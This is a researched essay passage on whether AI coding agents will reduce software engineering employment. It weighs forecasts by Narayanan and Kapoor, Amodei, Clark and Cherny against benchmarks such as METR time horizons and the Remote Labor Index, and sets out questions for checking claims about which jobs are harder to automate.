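The most important exception is AI that completes projects without an engineer. In the formula, every program needs some of an engineer's time, so more software always means more work for engineers. But extra demand for projects that AI can complete alone creates no jobs. In the favourable case above, employment would rise by 14%. If AI also completed a third of all projects alone, engineers would be left with two thirds of the work, and employment would fall by about 24% (1.14 × 2/3 = 0.76).

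The formula fails at the extreme. As AI improves, *A* grows without limit, and if *e* is above 1, the predicted number of engineers does too. But if AI could do everything an engineer does for less money, companies would have little reason to hire engineers, however much software people wanted.

### Will companies still need engineers?

The long-term dispute is mostly about whether AI can do the whole job. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't, because deciding and delivering both require people who deeply understand the program and the business. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

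They conclude that even instant, perfect coding would change things only slightly, but that depends on how much of an engineer's time coding takes. If it takes 9%, the lowest figure in the studies they cite, making it instant raises output by about 10%. If it takes 61%, the highest figure, output rises to about 2.6 times its old level. With *e* = 0.5, the first increase would reduce employment by about 5% and the second by about 38%.

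The crane comparison is also consistent with large job losses. A crane needs an operator, but one operator can replace many people who used to carry loads by hand. Similarly, if people must always stay in charge of software, some engineers will keep their jobs, but possibly only a few. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore also depends on demand growing quickly, which they expect.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects much greater losses. He told Axios in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Chen and Stratton quote his warning of "an oncoming white collar bloodbath". In *Import AI 464*, Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, expects new organisations with very few people, or none, to compete with ordinary companies and take over parts of the economy, which is a reason to think that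 existing companies' habits won't protect workers.

Clark accepts that people will learn to use AI and invent new kinds of work, but he bets that AI's abilities will grow faster than people can find things they still do better. He cites rising scores on the Remote Labor Index as evidence. The rise is a reasonable sign of progress, but the index leaves out most of what programmers do after writing the code, and completing a project doesn't show that AI can run a company. Anthropic benefits when customers and investors believe that its products can replace expensive labour, although a company that only wanted to sell AI might prefer not to predict mass unemployment.

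The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that part of their case depends on today's AI being unreliable. If agents became more reliable than human reviewers, a company that still paid people to check everything could lose customers to a cheaper rival.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that society could still require people to be accountable, as liability laws and industry-specific rules already do to some extent. This argument is stronger for medical devices and banking than for most software. Even where the law requires human accountability, a few people may be enough to meet the requirement.

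Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly against the idea that office workers will make their own software instead of hiring engineers. People expected the same of earlier programming languages such as COBOL and SQL. It didn't happen, because making good decisions about a program was harder than learning to write one. Agents are a bigger change than a new language, since they accept plain English. But in a study they cite of open-source developers, vibe-coded changes introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of changes made by people alone. The developers had volunteered to share their records, so they may not be typical.

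Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so today's low job losses don't refute it. The payroll data fit its emphasis on entry-level work, but the 11% fall among young workers in exposed jobs is still far from the half in his forecast, and those workers are less than a tenth of the sample's workforce. For experienced engineers, the evidence so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. If AI were taking over deciding and delivering as well as coding, companies should start to need fewer senior engineers, but in 2026 those were the people they most wanted to hire.

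## How can a claim about which jobs are harder be checked?

People who say that one job is harder than another often leave out details that a listener needs, such as which tasks they have in mind or how often AI has to succeed. Seven questions help to find what is missing:

1. Does "harder" mean harder to learn, to do well, to automate, to check or to hand over?
2. Which tasks stand for the job, and who chose them?
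3. Who is the human comparison, a newcomer or an expert who knows the setting?
4. How often does AI have to succeed?
5. Who judged the result?
6. How old is the evidence, and which model did researchers test?
7. What does the speaker gain if people believe the claim?

### Tasks, people and success rates

The choice of tasks can change a result greatly. On METR's software tasks, the best AI systems had a time horizon of about an hour in early 2025. Epoch AI pointed out that a similar calculation for chess would have given computers of the early 1990s a time horizon of hours or days. Yet at the time of Epoch AI's comparison, the best AI system could do only a little over 40% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer use whose tasks took people a median of 112 seconds.

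Tasks are also easier when researchers separate them from the rest of the work. AI can write a good email in seconds, but answering a message about a possible job also requires knowing whether the recipient wants it and when they are free to talk. A test that supplies this information leaves out the work of finding it.

The human comparison matters because people also fail at these tasks. Epoch AI notes that the people METR hired completed nearly all the tasks that take about four seconds, but only about half of those that take an hour. Some lacked the right expertise, and METR's pay scheme rewarded quick guesses and giving up early. An AI system that completes 60% of the hour-long tasks would do better than this group but might still do much worse than an engineer who has maintained the program for years.

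Requiring a higher success rate sharply shortens the time horizon. When METR raised the requirement from 50% to 80%, the best system's time horizon fell from an hour to about 15 minutes. A rough extrapolation to 99% gives about 36 seconds.

### How a ranking can reverse

The required success rate can also change which of two jobs looks easier for AI. Suppose AI succeeds 95% of the time on 60% of the work in job A and 20% of the time on the rest, for an average of 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20% = 65%. In job B, it succeeds 75% of the time on everything. Job B looks easier by average success, but an employer who requires a 90% success rate can give AI 60% of job A and none of job B.

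| Required success rate | Share of job A that AI can take over | Share of job B that AI can take over |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 60% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 0% |
| 97% | 0% | 0% |

This assumes the employer can tell the two kinds of task in job A apart beforehand. If they look the same until the work is finished, each task has a 65% chance of success, and AI can't take over any of job A at the 90% standard either.

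Easy checking can reverse the ranking again. Suppose a test catches every failure in job B and AI can try each task twice, with independent results. Its chance of success on each task rises to 1 − 0.25², or about 94%, so it can now take over the whole job. The same test would raise its success on the harder tasks in job A only from 20% to 36%. People may therefore agree on every success rate but disagree about which job is easier for AI, because they have different standards or different ways of checking in mind.

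### Judges, dates and interests

A score also depends on who judges the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on freelance projects, it passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's results as human judges did. Human judges can also be too generous. Brand and Burnham write that little is known about how the Remote Labor Index and GDPval get experts to judge work as a paying customer would, rather than by superficial features.

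Old evidence usually understates what AI can do, since the time horizon for software tasks now grows roughly tenfold a year. But an old test can also overstate what new models can do. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks are written as if a date that has since passed were still in the future. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

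A speaker's stake in a claim is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. Fortune (2025) observed that when technology companies boast about how much of their own work AI does, they are also encouraging customers to buy more AI. Engineers have a stake too, because their salaries depend partly on employers believing that the work needs them.

### "Coding is solved"

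Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and runs it at Anthropic, is the best-known source of the claim that AI has solved software engineering, but his own claim was narrower. On Lenny's Podcast in February 2026, he called coding "largely solved" but added "at least for the kind of programming that I do", according to an unofficial transcript on Versolexis. The episode's title, given in Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code*, omits that condition.

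Knowing which tasks Cherny meant resolves much of the disagreement. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he says he works on fairly new and simple programs. He says coding is not solved yet for customers such as NASA, whose programs are very large and complicated. He also says that typing code used to take perhaps half of his day, and that he spent the rest on work such as planning, debugging and talking to users.

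Cherny doesn't say how often Claude's first attempt is right. He said on the podcast that he had not edited a line of code by hand since November 2025 but still checked the code (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). At Anthropic, Claude reviews every pull request, and then people review it too. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was planning to go public, so it had a lot to gain from the claim.

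AI can now turn a clear description into working code for many programs. Mastykarz (2026), in *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, accepts this, but points out that before adding a single button, an engineer in a large organisation has to find out which team is responsible for that part of the program, what security rules apply, and why nobody has added it before. Seldo (2026), in *We are all Product Engineers now*, considers agents very good at writing code but mediocre at reviewing, testing, repairing and running it, though he expects them to learn these things too.

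Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 20 January 2026 that AI could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to 12 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year*. The forecast looks unlikely to come true by the later deadline, 20 January 2027, because OpenAI's agents were finishing an estimated 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help in October. However, those tasks came from AI researchers at a different company.

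Researchers could settle the question by drawing tasks at random from the backlogs of large, old programs and comparing how well AI agents and the programs' own engineers complete them. A task would count as finished only if the change reached customers without human help and nobody had to undo it within, say, six months.

### "AI writes 95% of the code, so companies need far fewer engineers"

In March 2025, Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said that AI had written at least 95% of the code at about a quarter of its current companies. He told CNBC that founders therefore "don't need a team of 50 or 100 engineers" (LeadDev, 2025). Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, went further in 2023, saying that AI already generated 41% of the code on GitHub and predicting that there would be no programmers in five years (The Decoder, *In five years, there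 will be no programmers left*).

Tan didn't say that a company whose code is 95% AI-written needs 95% fewer engineers, but people often interpret such figures that way. Amodei complained about this in February 2026, in an interview with Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He had predicted in 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code, and people thought he meant that companies would not need 90% of their engineers. He called the two claims "worlds apart" and described several stages between them:

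- AI writes 90% of the lines of code, and later all of them.
- AI does 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, including testing and setting up systems, and later all the tasks they do today.
- Engineers move to new, higher-level work, such as managing AI.
- Demand for engineers falls by 90%.

Amodei expects the last stage to come, but a company can reach the first stage without being close to the last. Patel points out that compilers already produce all the instructions a computer runs, and nobody concludes from this that programmers do no work.

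A large cut in coding time can lead to a much smaller cut in the number of engineers a company needs. Suppose engineers spend half their time writing code, as Cherny once did, and AI reduces that time by 90% but leaves the rest of their work unchanged. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 55, so a company that wants the same amount of software needs 45% fewer engineers. If coding takes 30% of their time, it needs 27% fewer. A company that wants more software may need as many engineers as before. Amodei said in 2025 that when Claude writes 90% of the code, a company usually needs "just as many software engineers", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

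Two companies illustrate the difference. Dennis Woodside, chief executive of the business software company Freshworks, said in May 2026 that AI wrote more than half of its code. The Star's *Freshworks to cut 11% jobs as AI reshapes software industry* (2026) reports that the job cuts affected departments across the company, which had about 4,500 employees, and that some of the savings came from merging sales teams and removing management layers. At Anthropic, Cherny estimated that the engineering team had roughly quadrupled in a year, while pull requests per engineer had tripled. Anthropic was growing extremely fast, so it isn't a typical employer, but it shows that a team can expand while AI writes nearly all of its code.

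The share of code written by AI is also hard to measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* explains that OpenAI's figure could mean AI writes 80% of the lines, or only that it has some part in 80% of the work. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes Amodei's statement that his 90% prediction came true at Anthropic, partly because the share depends on which code one counts.

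Tan is probably right that a new company can build its first product with fewer engineers than before. It is unclear whether it will still need fewer once it has thousands of customers and an old program to maintain. Researchers could find out by following Tan's companies for several years and comparing them with earlier start-ups that had similar sales. In established companies, the number of engineers depends largely on what managers want. Amodei said in May 2026 that these companies can do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the resources they have (Fortune (2026)).

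### "AI fails at nearly all remote work, so remote jobs are safe"

*Why AI agents aren't replacing remote workers any time soon* (Tsipursky, 9 December 2025) relies on the first results of the Remote Labor Index, in which the best agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects. United Nations University recommends the same study as a reply to anyone who predicts that AI will replace all remote workers within five years.

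The score was good evidence about the agents of 2025, but one year's score isn't enough to refute a forecast about the next five years. Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers behind the index, told The Washington Post (2026) only that "current models" were not close to automating real jobs. By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8%, partly because agents had more time and better tools.

The choice of tasks also matters, because AI's average score across all remote work could be higher or lower than 2.5%. United Nations University describes the 2.5% as the score for "the easy stuff", because the index leaves out customer service, project management and other work with live human contact. But the index also leaves out content writing, which AI could often do already, and most kinds of software development.

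The index sets a high standard. The freelancers whose work AI had to match had each worked at least 2,000 hours and earned at least $23,000 on Upwork, according to Brand and Burnham. A result also counts only if a client would accept the whole project. If AI completes none of a freelancer's 30-hour projects but does enough of each one to leave 15 hours of work, the automation rate is zero, yet clients need half as many hours of human work. Jobs may therefore be at risk even when the rate is low. They may also survive a high rate, because the projects leave out long conversations with clients and knowledge of a company's plans.

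The evidence still supports the claim that agents in 2025 could seldom replace an experienced freelancer on a complete audio, video or design project. Allwork.Space (2026) adds that jobs are bundles of tasks that also involve accountability, trust and knowledge of an institution's history, an argument that doesn't go out of date when a new model appears. To find out how much this protects remote workers, researchers could take a random sample of everything they do, including work the index omits, and measure how many human hours each project needs with the latest AI.

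### "My job is too complex for AI"

The software engineer Ewerlöf argued in *Coding is NOT solved* (26 September 2026) that people who think language models write decent code don't understand how code works. He attributes the opposite view to "token sellers", companies that charge for the use of AI models. He bases his view on experience, as he was an early user of AI tools and has built software with them for four years.

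Ewerlöf's main argument is about responsibility. He writes that engineers "cannot offload our understanding to AI", and that they need this understanding to take ownership of a program. That makes engineering hard to hand over even if AI writes excellent code. He accepts that nobody needs to read the code of a prototype or a program made for personal use. His essay reached second place on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and he reports that the comments were overwhelmingly positive. This response shows that many programmers agree with him, but it doesn't test what AI can do.

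People who work in an occupation know things that outsiders miss. An Amazon engineer told reporters that managers encouraged staff to use AI even where it had no obvious use, and that staff had little room to disagree (WYSU, 2025). If employees hesitate to report failures, executives may understand AI's limits less well than the people who use it every day.

But experience can also mislead. Griffith, for example, expected software to be the last field that AI would change. Cherny describes a similar mistake in the Versolexis transcript. He was searching by hand for the cause of a memory leak in Claude Code when a newer colleague asked Claude to find it, and Claude was faster. Cherny says that people who have used AI for a long time can get stuck in habits they formed with weaker models.

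Research on how well people judge AI does not show a simple bias. In a quiz by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, people predict whether GPT-4 can do particular tasks. Epoch AI reports that the median participant seems to have done worse than someone who gave every task a 50% chance. In a 2025 survey that Epoch AI also cites, 27% of respondents said they never intentionally used AI at work, and 58% of those said this was because AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their work. Some of them are surely right, but people who have never tried AI on their own tasks have little evidence about how well it would do them.

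People can also expect too much of AI in their own work. The experienced developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much it would help them, though economists and machine-learning specialists overestimated this even more. But the trial measured only how much AI helps, and people who overestimate that could also overestimate how hard their job is to automate.

To test directly for bias, researchers could ask lawyers, accountants and programmers to predict how well AI will do on a sample of tasks from all three occupations. They would then give AI the tasks and have independent experts judge the results without knowing who or what produced them. If each group underestimated AI more on its own tasks than on the others', that would be good evidence that people overrate how hard their own work is for AI. Having human professionals do the same tasks would also show how often they fail.
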